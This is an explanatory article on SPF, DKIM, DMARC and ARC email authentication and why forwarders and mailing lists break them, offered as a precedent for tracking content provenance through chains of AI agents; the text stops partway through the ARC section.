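# Email authentication through forwarding intermediaries as a precedent for provenance in chains of AI agents

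## Sender checks in email, and the same problem in agent chains

Email authentication lets a mail server check whether the internet domain named in an incoming message (the part of an address after the @ sign) took part in sending it. Three methods are widely used. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the machine that delivers the message. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks a cryptographic signature on it. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) compares the results with the author address the reader sees. All three work when a message travels directly from the sender's server to the recipient's, but they often fail once a forwarder or mailing list has handled it. Mail engineers have since designed two remedies, the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) and DKIM2, in which the systems along the way add their own signed records.

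Chains of AI agents raise a similar problem. One company's agent reads a document, another's summarizes it, and a third's spends money based on the summary. Any of them may rewrite what it receives, which mail servers mostly don't do. The last agent has to decide whether to act on text from a source it has never dealt with. Email is the easier version of this problem, and people have been trying to solve it for about twenty years, with several failed attempts.

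### The envelope and the From address

Mail servers pass messages to one another with the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). Each transfer from one system to the next is a hop, and at each hop the message travels with two sets of addresses, one in the envelope and one in the header. The sending server first gives the envelope addresses: MAIL FROM, the mailbox for failure notices, and RCPT TO, the recipient's mailbox. It then sends the message itself, which consists of header fields and a body. Servers use the envelope addresses to route mail, while people read the header, mainly the From address, to see who the author is.

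Suppose that Alice, who works at a bank, writes to Bob. Apart from greetings and replies between the two servers, this is the whole transmission:

```
MAIL FROM:<alice@bank.example>
RCPT TO:<bob@mail.example>
DATA
From: Alice <alice@bank.example>
To: Bob <bob@mail.example>
Subject: Thursday's meeting
Date: Mon, 1 Jun 2026 09:00:00 +0000

The meeting has moved to 3 pm.

Alice
```

Everything above DATA is envelope, and Bob will normally never see it. Here MAIL FROM and the From address agree, but SMTP does not require them to. Sometimes they differ for good reason. For example, a bank that hires a company to send its newsletter may want the failure notices to go to that company. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) starts from the fact that any machine putting mail into the system can use any domain name in each of these places. A forger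 can therefore write `crook.example` on the envelope and Alice's address in the From field, and Bob's screen will show a message from Alice.

### Hashes, signatures and keys in the DNS

Two cryptographic tools make it possible to do better. The first is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the one in common use, produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same value, and changing one letter gives a completely different value. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a value, so a hash can be used to identify the exact text.

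A digital signature ties a text's hash to whoever holds a particular key. The signer generates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. Someone without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, and a signature copied from one text to another fails because the hashes differ.

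That leaves the question of where Bob's server gets the bank's public key. It gets it from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's distributed directory, in which the owner of a domain publishes data under the domain's own name. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, count it as an advantage that no outside authority has to issue certificates: the receiver asks the claimed signer's domain directly. SPF and DMARC use the same directory. The bank in the example publishes three text records:

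```
bank.example                  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
june._domainkey.bank.example  "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=<public key>"
_dmarc.bank.example           "v=DMARC1; p=reject;
                               rua=mailto:reports@bank.example"
```

All three checks depend on correct DNS answers. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) warns that an attacker who can feed false answers to Bob's server can make forged mail look genuine, or genuine mail look forged. Signed DNS records are one defence.

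### SPF checks the sending machine

An SPF check tests only whether the domain in MAIL FROM authorises the IP address of the machine delivering the message.

When Alice's mail arrives, Bob's server sees a connection from 192.0.2.10. It takes `bank.example` from MAIL FROM, fetches the SPF record and reads the terms from left to right until one matches. The term `ip4:192.0.2.10` matches. A term without a sign counts as having a plus, so the result is "pass". If the connection had come from 203.0.113.7, the address term would not have matched, and the server would have gone on to `all`, which matches every address. The minus sign in front of `all` means "fail". A domain owner who is less sure can replace it with a tilde, for "softfail" (this machine is probably not ours), or a question mark, for "neutral" (no statement either way). A domain with no SPF record produces "none", and SPF has two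 further results for errors.

Failure notices usually carry an empty MAIL FROM, so the check uses the name that the sending machine gave in its greeting. Kitterman also recommends checking that name separately for ordinary mail, though DMARC does not use the result.

An SPF pass is less reliable when the domain owner's record covers more addresses. The bank here lists a single machine, but lax enforcement in the past led many real owners to publish what Herr and Levine call "extremely broad" records, which cover extensive ranges of addresses. Anyone who can send from an address in such a range gets a pass. The working group behind the new DMARC standard debated dropping SPF from DMARC altogether but did not reach agreement.

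### DKIM checks a signature on the content

A DKIM check tests whether a domain's signature over chosen header fields and a hash of the body still verifies when the message arrives. The bank's outgoing server, not Alice, holds the private key. Before the message leaves, the server adds one more field at the top of the header:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed;
    d=bank.example; s=june; h=from:to:subject:date;
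    bh=<body hash>; b=<signature>
```

The `d` tag names the signing domain. The `s` tag, the selector, picks out one of the domain's keys, so that an owner can replace keys or give a separate one to an outside contractor. The `h` tag lists the header fields that the signature covers. The signer may choose them, except that From must be among them. To fill in the last two tags, the server computes:

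```
body hash    =  H(body)
header hash  =  H(From, To, Subject, Date,
                  DKIM-Signature with b= left empty)
signature    =  Sign(private key, header hash)
```

H is the hash function. The DKIM-Signature field contains the body hash and is included in the header hash, so the signature also covers the body.

Bob's server repeats the work from the other end:

1. It combines `s` and `d` into the name `june._domainkey.bank.example` and fetches the public key from there.
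2. It hashes the body that arrived and compares the result with `bh`.
3. It hashes the listed header fields, together with the DKIM-Signature field minus the value of `b`, and uses the public key to test `b` against that hash.

If both comparisons succeed, the check passes and yields one piece of information, the domain `bank.example`.

Some mail systems change spacing in transit, so both servers first put the text into a standard form. The bank chose the "relaxed" form for both header and body. This form ignores differences such as doubled spaces and, in the header, re-wrapped lines. The "simple" form allows almost no changes. Under either form, the signature fails if a word changes. For example, if "3 pm" in the body becomes "4 pm" on the way, the body hash no longer matches.

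A signature can fail because someone forged the message or because a harmless server altered a line. Crocker and colleagues note that a receiver has no general way to find out whether a broken signature was ever valid, and they advise treating a message with only broken signatures exactly like one with none.

The signature also doesn't cover the envelope addresses, which are in neither hash, so a copy of the signed message verifies wherever it is delivered. The signing domain can be unrelated to the From address, because DKIM lets an organisation take some responsibility for a message, and that organisation may be the author's employer, a relay or a mailing list. An attacker who owns `crook.example` can publish a key for it and sign a message with Alice's address in the From field, and the signature will verify as that of `crook.example`.

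### DMARC connects the result to the visible author

SPF and DKIM each give the receiver a domain that took part. DMARC adds the requirement that this domain match the one in the From address, which is what "alignment" means. The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the current version in May 2026 to replace an informational document of 2015. In that version a message passes under the following condition:

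```
a DMARC record applies to the From domain, AND
   (  SPF passes, and the MAIL FROM domain
      aligns with the From domain
   OR a DKIM signature verifies, and its d= domain
      aligns with the From domain  )
```

A message needs only one aligned pass. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical. Relaxed alignment, the default, requires only that they belong to the same organisational domain, meaning the highest domain under the same administration. Mail with `news.bank.example` on the envelope and `bank.example` in the From address has relaxed alignment but not strict. To find the organisational domain, the receiver looks for DMARC records at the name itself and then at each parent in turn, stopping after eight queries so that nobody can exhaust a server with very long names.

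Herr and Levine give a practical reason for insisting on a match, even though a bank may have good reasons to let another company send its mail. Domain owners have no generally accepted way to publish a list of outside domains that may sign on their behalf, so a receiver cannot tell the bank's newsletter company from a crook with a valid signature. The bank can still use such a company by giving it a DKIM key under the bank's own domain.

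The DMARC record also states what the owner would like receivers to do with mail that fails. The `p` tag takes one of three values:

- `none`: the owner expresses no preference.
- `quarantine`: the owner regards such mail as suspicious, though it may be valid.
- `reject`: the owner regards the failure as a clear sign that the use of the domain is not valid.

These policies are requests, and the receiver makes the final decision. It may deliver mail that fails under `reject` or refuse mail that passes. The domain owner can also use `rua` in the record to give an address for reports. Receivers send summaries there, ideally at least once a day, of the mail they have seen under the domain's name. Owners usually begin with `none` and read these reports for a while, because most organisations have forgotten about some server or contractor that sends mail for them.

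Bob's server takes `bank.example` from the From field of Alice's message and finds the record at `_dmarc.bank.example`. SPF and DKIM have both passed for `bank.example`, which is identical to the From domain, and either pass would have been enough. The message passes DMARC, so the server does not apply the `reject` request.

### What a pass proves

Alice's direct message is one of several that might reach Bob. In the table below, every domain involved publishes all three kinds of record.

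| What happens | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice writes from the bank's server | pass for `bank.example` | pass for `bank.example` | pass |
| A crook puts Alice in the From field, and `crook.example` on the envelope and in the signature | pass for `crook.example` | pass for `crook.example` | fail |
| A crook puts `bank.example` on the envelope too, and does not sign | fail | no signature | fail |
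| A crook registers `bank-alerts.example` and uses it throughout | pass for `bank-alerts.example` | pass for `bank-alerts.example` | pass |
| A dishonest employee of the bank sends Bob a false figure | pass for `bank.example` | pass for `bank.example` | pass |

DMARC was designed to catch exact copies of somebody else's domain, so it catches the second and third cases. It lets the look-alike domain through because the crook owns it. It would also let through a message whose display name, the free text beside the address, reads "Alice, Example Bank". Herr and Levine place both tricks outside what DMARC tries to solve.

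The dishonest employee matters more for what follows. A pass means that the domain in the From address took part in sending the message, through an authorised machine or a private key. The checks ignore the part of the address before the @ sign, so they cannot distinguish Alice from her colleagues, and the bank's own server has to stop one employee from writing as another. A pass also does not show that the sender is honest. Spammers can obtain SPF passes with disposable domains, as Kitterman points out, and a trusted network can send out viruses. A valid DKIM signature shows that the signed text has not changed since signing and, in the words of Crocker and colleagues, "asserts nothing else" about its end-to-end integrity. A false statement signed by the bank therefore still passes the check if it arrives unchanged.

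Even the conclusion that the domain took part can be too strong. Suppose the bank gives an outside agency control of `events.bank.example`. The agency can publish an SPF record there, use that name in the envelope sender address and write `alice@bank.example` in the From field. Under relaxed alignment the message passes, although nobody at the bank approved it. Strict alignment prevents this, but Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners have found relaxed alignment sufficient.

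The checks are still useful because they let a receiver identify which domain is responsible for a message. The receiver can then keep a record of how that domain behaves and treat its mail accordingly. Without the checks, any forger could exploit a domain's reputation by using its name.

### The same question in a chain of agents

Suppose Alice writes to a mailing list, `list@club.example`, which sends her message on to its subscribers, including `bob@mail.example`. The message now takes two hops instead of one. The list is an intermediary, a system between the originator and the final receiver, and its changes to the envelope and the text can break the checks that worked over one hop. Bob's server still has to determine whether the message comes from Alice's bank, but its only direct contact is with the club.

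An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses the next step towards a goal someone has set. A tool is a program or service that an agent calls for a particular job, such as fetching a document or placing an order. The tool returns a result, and the agent decides what to do next. An agent chain is a sequence of agents and tools, possibly belonging to different organisations, in which each works on what the previous one passed on.

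For example, a supplier publishes a price list with a unit price of 1,240 euros and a minimum order of 50 units. It signs the file with a private key and publishes the matching public key under its own domain, much as the bank does for its mail. A research agent at one firm uses a tool to fetch the list, checks the signature and writes up what it found. A second firm's agent condenses the write-up. A third firm's purchasing agent reads the condensed version and places an order.

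The research agent is in Bob's position in the direct case. It has the supplier's exact text and a valid signature, so it knows which domain published the terms. The signature does not guarantee that the supplier will honour them, just as it did not guarantee the bank's figures. One hop later, the purchasing agent receives a write-up with new text and a new hash, so the supplier's signature does not verify against it. The second firm can sign its condensed version, but the purchasing agent can then verify only that the second firm signed it, not what the supplier published.

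Suppose the condensed version reads "1,240 euros a unit" and omits the minimum order. The price is correct and nobody lied, but a purchasing agent that needs 20 units places an order for 24,800 euros when the supplier's minimum order costs 62,000. The agent had only that sentence and the second firm's signature, so it could not have known that a condition was missing or who had left it out.

DKIM relies on relays typically making no substantive change to a message, as Crocker and colleagues observe at the outset. A mailing list that adds a footer is an awkward exception. Designers of agent chains cannot count on intermediaries to leave the text intact. In the purchase, the second firm's agent is there to change it.

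The purchasing agent needs provenance, a record of where content came from, who handled it and what they changed. Bob needs the same when Alice's message reaches him through the club. Both must work out what they can know about the original sender when everything they receive has come through an intermediary.

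## Why forwarders and mailing lists break those checks

A mailing list usually destroys the proof that both SPF and DKIM provide. SPF's proof is path-bound, meaning that a pass applies to one connection from one machine, while DKIM's is content-bound, meaning that a signature applies to one text, whatever route the text takes. The supplier's signature in the purchasing example was also content-bound, so an agent that received a condensed version could not use the signature to verify it.

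Suppose the list at `club.example` handles Alice's message in the usual way. Its server puts a tag in front of the subject, adds a footer and sends this to Bob:

```
MAIL FROM:<bounces@club.example>
RCPT TO:<bob@mail.example>
DATA
DKIM-Signature: (the bank's, as before)
From: Alice <alice@bank.example>
To: list@club.example
Subject: [club] Thursday's meeting
Date: Mon, 1 Jun 2026 09:00:00 +0000

The meeting has moved to 3 pm.

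Alice
--
Club list. To leave, write to leave@club.example
```

Alice's address is still in the From field, so Bob's server looks up the bank's DMARC record. The message fails the DMARC check because it has no aligned pass for `bank.example`.

### A new machine fails SPF

Alice's message reached the club from the bank's machine and passed SPF. The club then opened a new connection to Bob's server from its own address, 198.51.100.20. Bob's server can check only that second connection, and the earlier pass left nothing in the message that Bob's server could verify.

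The club can put either Alice's address or its own in MAIL FROM, but neither produces an SPF pass that counts for DMARC. If it keeps `alice@bank.example`, Bob's server looks for 198.51.100.20 in the bank's SPF record and does not find it, so SPF fails. If the club uses its own address, as above, SPF passes for `club.example`, which does not align with the From address. Martin, Lear and colleagues (2016), in *Interoperability Issues between Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, found that with forwarding in general, only DKIM can still produce a result that counts for DMARC, unless the forwarder belongs to the sender's own mail system.

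The bank could add the club's machine to its SPF record, but the club could then send any message in the bank's name. The bank would also have to extend the same trust to every other forwarder. It usually doesn't know who they are, because recipients set up forwarding themselves, for example from an old university address to a personal one. Adams and Levine (2026), in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, judge it infeasible for senders to cover every possible forwarder and describe SPF as failing "by design" when mail is forwarded.

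The `-all` at the end of the bank's record adds another risk. Some servers check SPF as soon as they have the MAIL FROM address and, if it fails, refuse the message before receiving the header, which contains the DKIM signature. Herr and Levine warn that such servers can reject mail that would have passed DMARC. The bank's DMARC reports will not show these rejections, because a server that stops this early never receives the From address.

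### An edit fails DKIM

A DKIM signature stays valid through any number of servers if they pass the message on unchanged. But the club's server changed the subject and the body, so neither the header hash nor the body hash matches what the bank signed.

DKIM does tolerate some changes of spacing, because both servers put the text into a standard form before they hash it. Crocker and colleagues call this step canonicalization. It affects only the hash calculation, and the message itself travels as it was. The signer picks one form for the header and one for the body:

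| Form | Header | Body |
|---|---|---|
| simple | leave everything as it is | ignore empty lines at the end |
| relaxed | put field names in lower case, join wrapped lines, reduce each run of spaces and tabs to one space, delete spaces around the colon and at the end of the field | reduce each run of spaces and tabs to one space, delete spaces at line ends, ignore empty lines at the end |

A signer that states no preference gets "simple" for both. Under the bank's choice, "relaxed" for both, its subject line fares as follows:

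```
as the bank sent it:    Subject: Thursday's meeting
after an untidy relay:  SUBJECT:  Thursday's   meeting
relaxed form of both:   subject:Thursday's meeting

after the club's list:  Subject: [club] Thursday's meeting
relaxed form:           subject:[club] Thursday's meeting
```

The untidy relay does no harm, but the tag changes the hash. The relaxed form even fails on some changes that no reader would notice. If a server converts a message from one character encoding to another, "Café" may travel as "Caf=C3=A9" and look the same on Bob's screen, but the signed bytes have changed. Martin and colleagues list several other harmless causes, including servers that correct a badly formatted date, virus scanners that remove an attachment, and filters that rewrite links to check them when someone clicks. Senders can avoid some of these failures by converting a message to a plain encoding before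 signing it.

A more tolerant form could ignore tags and footers, but it would need a rule for telling a harmless footer from added text that changes the meaning. Crocker and colleagues point out that even ignoring changes in spacing is risky, because someone could adjust the gaps between words to form letters and so add a crude message to a signed one.

DKIM's optional `l` tag addresses the footer problem by specifying how many bytes of the body the signature covers, counted after canonicalization. Alice's message body is 41 bytes long, including line endings. If the bank sets `l=41`, Bob's server hashes only the first 41 bytes and ignores the club's footer, so the body hash matches again. The signature still fails because it covers the Subject field, which the club changed. If the bank also left the subject unsigned, the signature would survive the club's edits.

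It would also survive an attacker's edits. Anyone with a copy of the message could write a new subject and append any text. Bob couldn't see where the signed part ends, and he might not even see Alice's words. Crocker and colleagues explain that an attacker can exploit the structure of a message, or mail programs that interpret HTML loosely, to make the appended text replace the original on the screen. They tell signers to be "extremely wary" of the tag and suggest that receivers may wish to ignore signatures that use it. Martin and colleagues report that signers seldom use it for this reason. The tag often wouldn't help anyway, because when a message has several parts, such as plain text and an attachment, list software usually does more than append text at the end.

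Some lists have stopped editing messages, but many edits are useful to subscribers or central to how a particular list works. The tag helps subscribers recognise list mail, and the footer explains how to unsubscribe. Some lists remove attachments, replace banned words or let a moderator add comments. Martin and colleagues note that mail programs have come to rely on some of these changes to display list mail as users expect.

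### Four ways to forward a message

Forwarders differ in which addresses they change. In *Forward Pass*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023) forwarded mail through test accounts at 16 email providers and four mailing-list services to their own accounts, and worked out each service's method from the headers that arrived. They found four methods, all of which put the new recipient in RCPT TO.

- Plain forwarding changes nothing else. Seven providers used it, among them Yahoo, iCloud and Fastmail.
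- Forwarding with MAIL FROM set equal to From copies the author's address into the envelope. Only Outlook and the Hungarian provider Freemail did this.
- Remailing puts an address of the forwarder's own in MAIL FROM and leaves From alone. Seven providers, including Gmail, used it, as did the list services Google Groups, Mailman and Listserv.
- Remailing with modification also replaces the From address with one of the forwarder's own. The list service Gaggle was the only one to do this by default.

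The table applies each method to Alice's message. As before, every domain publishes all three kinds of record. "Untouched" means the club leaves the subject and body alone, and "edited" means it adds the tag and the footer.

| Method | Subject and body | SPF | Bank's DKIM signature | Aligned pass | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forwarding | untouched | fail | pass | DKIM | pass for `bank.example` |
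| Plain forwarding | edited | fail | fail | none | fail |
| MAIL FROM set equal to From | untouched | fail | pass | DKIM | pass for `bank.example` |
| MAIL FROM set equal to From | edited | fail | fail | none | fail |
| Remailing | untouched | pass for `club.example` | pass | DKIM | pass for `bank.example` |
| Remailing | edited | pass for `club.example` | fail | none | fail |
| Remailing with modification | untouched | pass for `club.example` | fail | SPF | pass for `club.example` |
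| Remailing with modification | edited | pass for `club.example` | fail | SPF | pass for `club.example` |

As long as Alice's address stays in the From field, the DMARC result depends only on whether the bank's signature survives. A plain forwarding address therefore causes little trouble for a sender that signs its mail, while a mailing list causes a lot. Changing the From address always breaks the bank's signature, because every DKIM signature must cover that field. The message then passes DMARC for the club's domain instead of the bank's.

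Plain forwarding and Outlook's method give the same result here because Alice's envelope and From addresses match. They differ for the bank's newsletter, which has the newsletter company's address in MAIL FROM. Plain forwarding keeps that address, while Outlook's method replaces it with the bank's. SPF normally fails either way, because neither the company nor the bank has authorised the forwarder's machine. But if the bank hosts its mail at Outlook, its SPF record covers Outlook's servers, so a message forwarded by Outlook's method gets an aligned pass, which attackers can exploit.

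The table leaves out the DKIM signature that a list can add itself. While Alice is in the From field, a signature by `club.example` verifies but does not align. It becomes useful once the club has put itself in the From field, especially if there is a second forwarder. Suppose Bob subscribed with an alumni address that forwards to `bob@mail.example`. SPF now fails for the club, as it did for the bank one hop earlier, so the message needs the club's signature to pass DMARC. If the alumni server leaves the text unchanged, that signature still verifies and the message passes for `club.example`.

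### Yahoo and AOL ask for rejection

Before spring 2014, no major mailbox provider had asked other servers to reject mail that used its domain but failed DMARC. Yahoo changed its policy for `yahoo.com` to `p=reject` on 4 April. AOL followed on 22 April, and Ridder (2014) shared the news with a mailing list for network operators that day in *AOL Mail updates DMARC policy to 'reject'*.

Both companies were under attack. According to *Yahoo to expand use of strict DMARC policy* (2015), a retrospective on the site of the industry group behind DMARC, criminals had secretly collected data on who corresponded with whom. They then sent millions of people phishing messages in the names of acquaintances with Yahoo accounts. In a statement that appears in Word to the Wise's *Yahoo Statement on DMARC policy* (2014), Yahoo reported that after the new policy took effect, the spoofers "were nearly stopped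 in their tracks" overnight. Neither account gives figures, and both come from parties with an interest in DMARC's success, but such a drop is plausible because DMARC catches direct forgery of a domain.

Receivers also refused mail from lists. *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014) describes the first weekend as John Levine saw it. Levine ran several small lists and later co-edited the current DMARC standard. When a subscriber to his church's list posted from her Yahoo account, Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself sent back a "blizzard of bounces". In a message to the IETF the same day, *Yahoo breaks every mailing list in the world including the IETF's* (2014), he pointed out that most mail from the IETF's own lists also failed DMARC, though the lists were doing nothing wrong.

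The refusals harmed people who had no connection with Yahoo. Virus Bulletin's *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists* (2014) explains the sequence with an example much like the one above:

1. A Yahoo user posts to a list, which adds its tag and footer and sends the message to all subscribers, including one at Gmail.
2. Gmail's server finds no aligned pass, follows Yahoo's request and refuses the message.
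3. The list software receives the refusal. It has no reason to think that the trouble lies with the author's domain, so it concludes that the subscriber's address no longer works.
4. It removes the subscriber from the list.

The subscriber at Gmail hadn't sent anything or chosen any policy. A similar fault had already occurred with ADSP, an earlier and now abandoned extension to DKIM, but on a smaller scale. Yahoo had far more users, and most lists had at least one Yahoo subscriber. Receivers also rejected legitimate mail that outside companies sent on behalf of Yahoo's customers, and Yahoo apologised for this.

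Levine accepted that Yahoo had a severe phishing problem but thought it had chosen the wrong solution. He understood the attack to be criminals writing to Yahoo's users while posing as Yahoo's administrators. If so, Yahoo could have refused the mail at its own servers without requiring anything of other mail operators. The DMARC group described a different attack, aimed at the contacts of Yahoo users, whichever mail provider those contacts used. Yahoo's own filters could not have protected a victim at Gmail, but a published policy could. The case for `p=reject` is much stronger if the group's account is right. Other large providers did reject mail because of Yahoo's policy, so it could at least have blocked such attacks outside Yahoo, as the group claimed.

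Supporters of the policy could also cite the DMARC group, which put the affected uses at a "tiny percentage" of the mail that AOL and Yahoo users sent and received, against millions of fraudulent messages blocked. Virus Bulletin suspected that Yahoo had made the same calculation and found too few list subscribers to matter. But the people who gained were not the people who lost. Yahoo decided alone and gave no warning, and list operators and their subscribers bore much of the burden. Yahoo seems to have accepted the complaint about the lack of warning, since it gave four weeks' notice before extending the policy to `ymail.com` and `rocketmail.com` in 2015.

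Levine had run mailing lists for years without sending spam, with SPF, DKIM and everything else in order, and the large providers rejected his mail anyway. His experience went against the argument, made by defenders of DMARC before 2014, that large receivers knew which servers ran lists and would make exceptions for them. Exceptions are also hard to make safely, because a receiver that accepts mail from any apparent list will also accept it from a forger who adds a tag and a footer. Martin and colleagues point out that a receiver doesn't know which lists its users have joined, and that some operators set strict alignment precisely to keep out unwanted mail from systems posing as mailing lists.

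### Lists replace the author's address

Lists adapted by changing the From address. Levine altered his own software within days so that it replaced Yahoo addresses with the words "Address redacted". On 9 April Herrin (2014), in *Re: Yahoo DMARC breakage*, predicted that list software would put the list's address in the From field and rely on Reply-To, a separate field that tells mail programs where to send an answer. That is roughly what happened:

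```
before:  From: Alice <alice@bank.example>

after:   From: Alice via Club <list@club.example>
         Reply-To: alice@bank.example
```

Martin and colleagues describe two variants. In one, the list can create a local address that forwards to the author, such as `alice=bank.example@user.club.example`. In the other, it can make the author's address unusable by adding an ending such as `.invalid`, though some servers distrust mail from a nonexistent domain.

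Bob's server runs the same check as before, but now on `club.example`. It looks up that domain's policy, finds an SPF pass for the domain and accepts the message. The result adds no information about Alice. Suppose the club's administrator changes "3 pm" to "4 pm" before sending the message on. Bob's server can't distinguish this altered copy from a copy with only a footer added, because both fail DMARC with Alice's address in the From field and both pass with the club's address there.

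The result is accurate in that the club did send the message, and Bob's server can hold the club responsible for it. But Alice's name now appears only as a display name or in Reply-To, and DMARC checks neither. Bob has to trust that the club put the right name there and checked that Alice's message was genuine before rewriting it. Martin and colleagues concede that the technique may "to some extent defeat the purpose of DMARC itself", since DMARC exists to verify the address a reader takes for the author's.

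Rewriting also makes lists more awkward to use. The "reply" and "reply all" commands in mail programs may no longer do what the user expects. Reply-To can restore one behaviour or another, depending on how the list is set up. Filters that sort mail by author may also need changing. An IETF draft, *MLM Transformations* (2022), observes that people hardly notice rewriting on some lists, such as those paired with a web forum, but it gets in the way of private replies on lists where members know one another.

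Some lists rewrite the From address only when they have to. Herr (2022), in *Re: Testing From-Munging*, discusses a message on an IETF list from a Proton Mail author whose From address had become `dkg=40protonmail.com@dmarc.ietf.org`, where `=40` stands for the @ sign. As Herr understood it, the IETF's software does this when the author's domain publishes a policy other than `none`, and Proton Mail's policy was `quarantine`. List mail therefore keeps the original addresses only of authors whose domains have no protective policy, and those are the addresses a forger can most easily use.

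Crocker argues in *Email Author Header Field* that the meaning of the From field has changed as a result. The field was supposed to identify the author, but it has become "dominated by its role as a handling identifier". Crocker, who also co-wrote the DKIM standard, proposes a new Author field to hold the name that lists remove from From. This would preserve the name, but DMARC checks only the From field, so a DMARC pass would prove nothing about the Author field. Martin and colleagues raise a similar objection to an older idea, an Original-From field, because mail programs do not display it consistently and an attacker can put anything in it unless the list's new signature covers it.

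Other repairs keep Alice's address but have their own drawbacks. A list can attach each original message, unaltered, to a message of its own, but Martin and colleagues reported in 2016 that many mail programs, particularly on phones, had difficulty displaying such messages. A list can refuse posts from any domain with a strict policy, but the people it excludes will complain. It can also recognise DMARC refusals by their error codes and stop removing subscribers because of them, though those subscribers still won't receive the message. Large receivers can work out from their own traffic which servers forward mail legitimately and make exceptions for them, but small receivers have less traffic to learn from.

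### What the 2026 standard asks for

In the current DMARC standard, Herr and Levine treat the events of 2014 as a mistake that should not be repeated, but accept that people will repeat it. They address both the domains that publish policies and the receivers that apply them.

Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish `p=reject`. This includes consumer services such as `yahoo.com`, as well as most employers. A domain that still wants the policy should first publish `p=none` for at least a month, then `p=quarantine` for at least as long, and compare what happened to its mail in each period. If it then publishes `p=reject`, it should forbid its users to post to mailing lists or warn them that their messages may not arrive. A domain with `p=reject` must not rely on SPF alone to pass DMARC, because even the simplest forwarding would then cause a failure.

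This advice sensibly distinguishes between kinds of sender. A bank that sends only signed notices to its customers loses very little by publishing `p=reject`, because the signature normally survives when a customer forwards those notices from an alumni address. The bank also has reason to publish it, since a forged notice could cost a customer money. Martin and colleagues go further, suggesting that receivers may not want to make any exceptions for high-risk mail such as financial transactions or medical records. If the bank's employees also write to mailing lists from the same domain, as Alice does, it is less clear that `p=reject` does more good than harm. A separate domain for employees would restore the distinction, but Martin and colleagues expect abusers to target all the active domains of a well-known brand equally.

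Receivers must not reject a message solely because the sender's domain publishes `p=reject`. They must also consider other evidence, such as the text of the message or the usual patterns in authentic mail from that domain. If they have no other evidence, they must treat the message as though the policy were `quarantine`. The document is inconsistent about how strict the first rule is. Two passages use "must not", which in IETF standards is an absolute prohibition, and another uses "should not", which allows exceptions for good reason.

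Quarantined mail usually goes to a spam folder. The receiver accepts the message, so the list gets no rejection and Bob stays subscribed, though he may never notice what Alice wrote. Liu and colleagues found that five of their 16 providers, including Outlook and Fastmail, already quarantined messages that failed under `p=reject`. They considered this a weakness because the spoofed message still reaches the recipient's account and attackers can combine this with other flaws. Three years later, the new standard made the same practice the default. Herr and Levine acknowledge that a receiver that overrides a sender's policy may accept more abusive mail.

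Herr and Levine write that few receivers make allowances for indirect mail and few organisations consider how their policies affect it. They add that their own advice is unlikely to change this. Receivers still often reject list mail with an unmodified From address, so all mailing-list software has adopted some form of From rewriting, which Herr and Levine call "far from ideal" but "firmly established".

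Forwarding is also one reason strict policies aren't more common. Liu and colleagues cite a May 2020 count that found roughly two-thirds of a million popular domains using the policy `none`. Some domain owners were careless, but many chose `none` because they feared losing legitimate mail. By default, receivers deliver mail that fails under `none`, including forgeries, although in the tests Outlook sent such mail to the spam folder and Gmail showed a warning.

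From rewriting was supposed to be a stopgap. The IETF set up a working group on forwarded mail in August 2014, and by 2016 Martin and colleagues could describe several ideas for letting mailing lists keep the author's address. One, which ARC uses, was to send the results of earlier checks with the message in a verifiable chain of custody, so that Bob's server could receive the results of the club's server's checks on Alice's original message. Another, which DKIM2 uses, was to record each intermediary's changes so that the receiver could reverse them and check the original signature. No such method was in wide use when the new DMARC standard appeared in May 2026.

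## How the Authenticated Received Chain lets intermediaries vouch for a message

Alice's message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC when it reached the club, but Bob's server cannot repeat those checks on the edited version. ARC lets the club record the results, sign them and send them with the message. Andersen, Long and colleagues (2019) defined ARC as an experiment in *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol*, and Adams and Levine now propose to end that experiment. The bank doesn't have to do anything for ARC to work, but Jones and Andersen (2020) note in *Recommended Usage of the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC)* that a sender has no way to ask intermediaries not to use it.

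Mail servers could already record such results in a header field called Authentication-Results. A provider's outermost server uses it to tell the filters and mail programs behind it what the checks found. Kucherawy (2019), in *Authentication-Results Header Field*, warns that the field often has no protection against tampering, so it is useful only among systems that already trust one another. Anyone can add such a field to a message, so a server must delete any incoming copy labelled as its own. If the club sent Bob's server an ordinary field reading "dmarc=pass", Bob's server would have no reason to believe it and might well delete it. ARC puts the same results in a new field and protects them with signatures.

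### The three fields of an ARC set

An intermediary that takes part in ARC is called a sealer. It adds three header fields, which together make up an ARC set:

| Field | Contents | What its signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Authentication-Results | the results of SPF, DKIM, DMARC and ARC checks when the message arrived | it has no signature of its own |
| ARC-Message-Signature | a signature made in the same way as DKIM's | the body and chosen header fields as the message leaves, without any ARC fields |
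| ARC-Seal | the chain status and a second signature | all ARC fields so far, and nothing else |

All three header fields carry the same instance number in an `i` tag. The first sealer uses `i=1`, the next uses `i=2`, and the numbers can go up to 50. Andersen and colleagues chose this limit to keep headers from growing too long while allowing for the rare message that passes through many intermediaries.

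The club adds the tag and the footer after it authenticates the incoming message but before it signs the outgoing one. Its results therefore describe the message as it arrived, while its message signature covers the edited version.

The sealer's message signature should cover any DKIM signatures already on the message. It must not cover ordinary Authentication-Results fields, because a later server may delete them, which would break the signature.

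The seal has no body hash. The sealer also can't choose which fields it covers, since the standard fixes both the fields and their order. A seal that contains a list of header fields, as a DKIM signature does, makes the whole chain invalid. The seal's `cv` tag gives the state of the chain when the message arrived:

- `none`: there was no chain.
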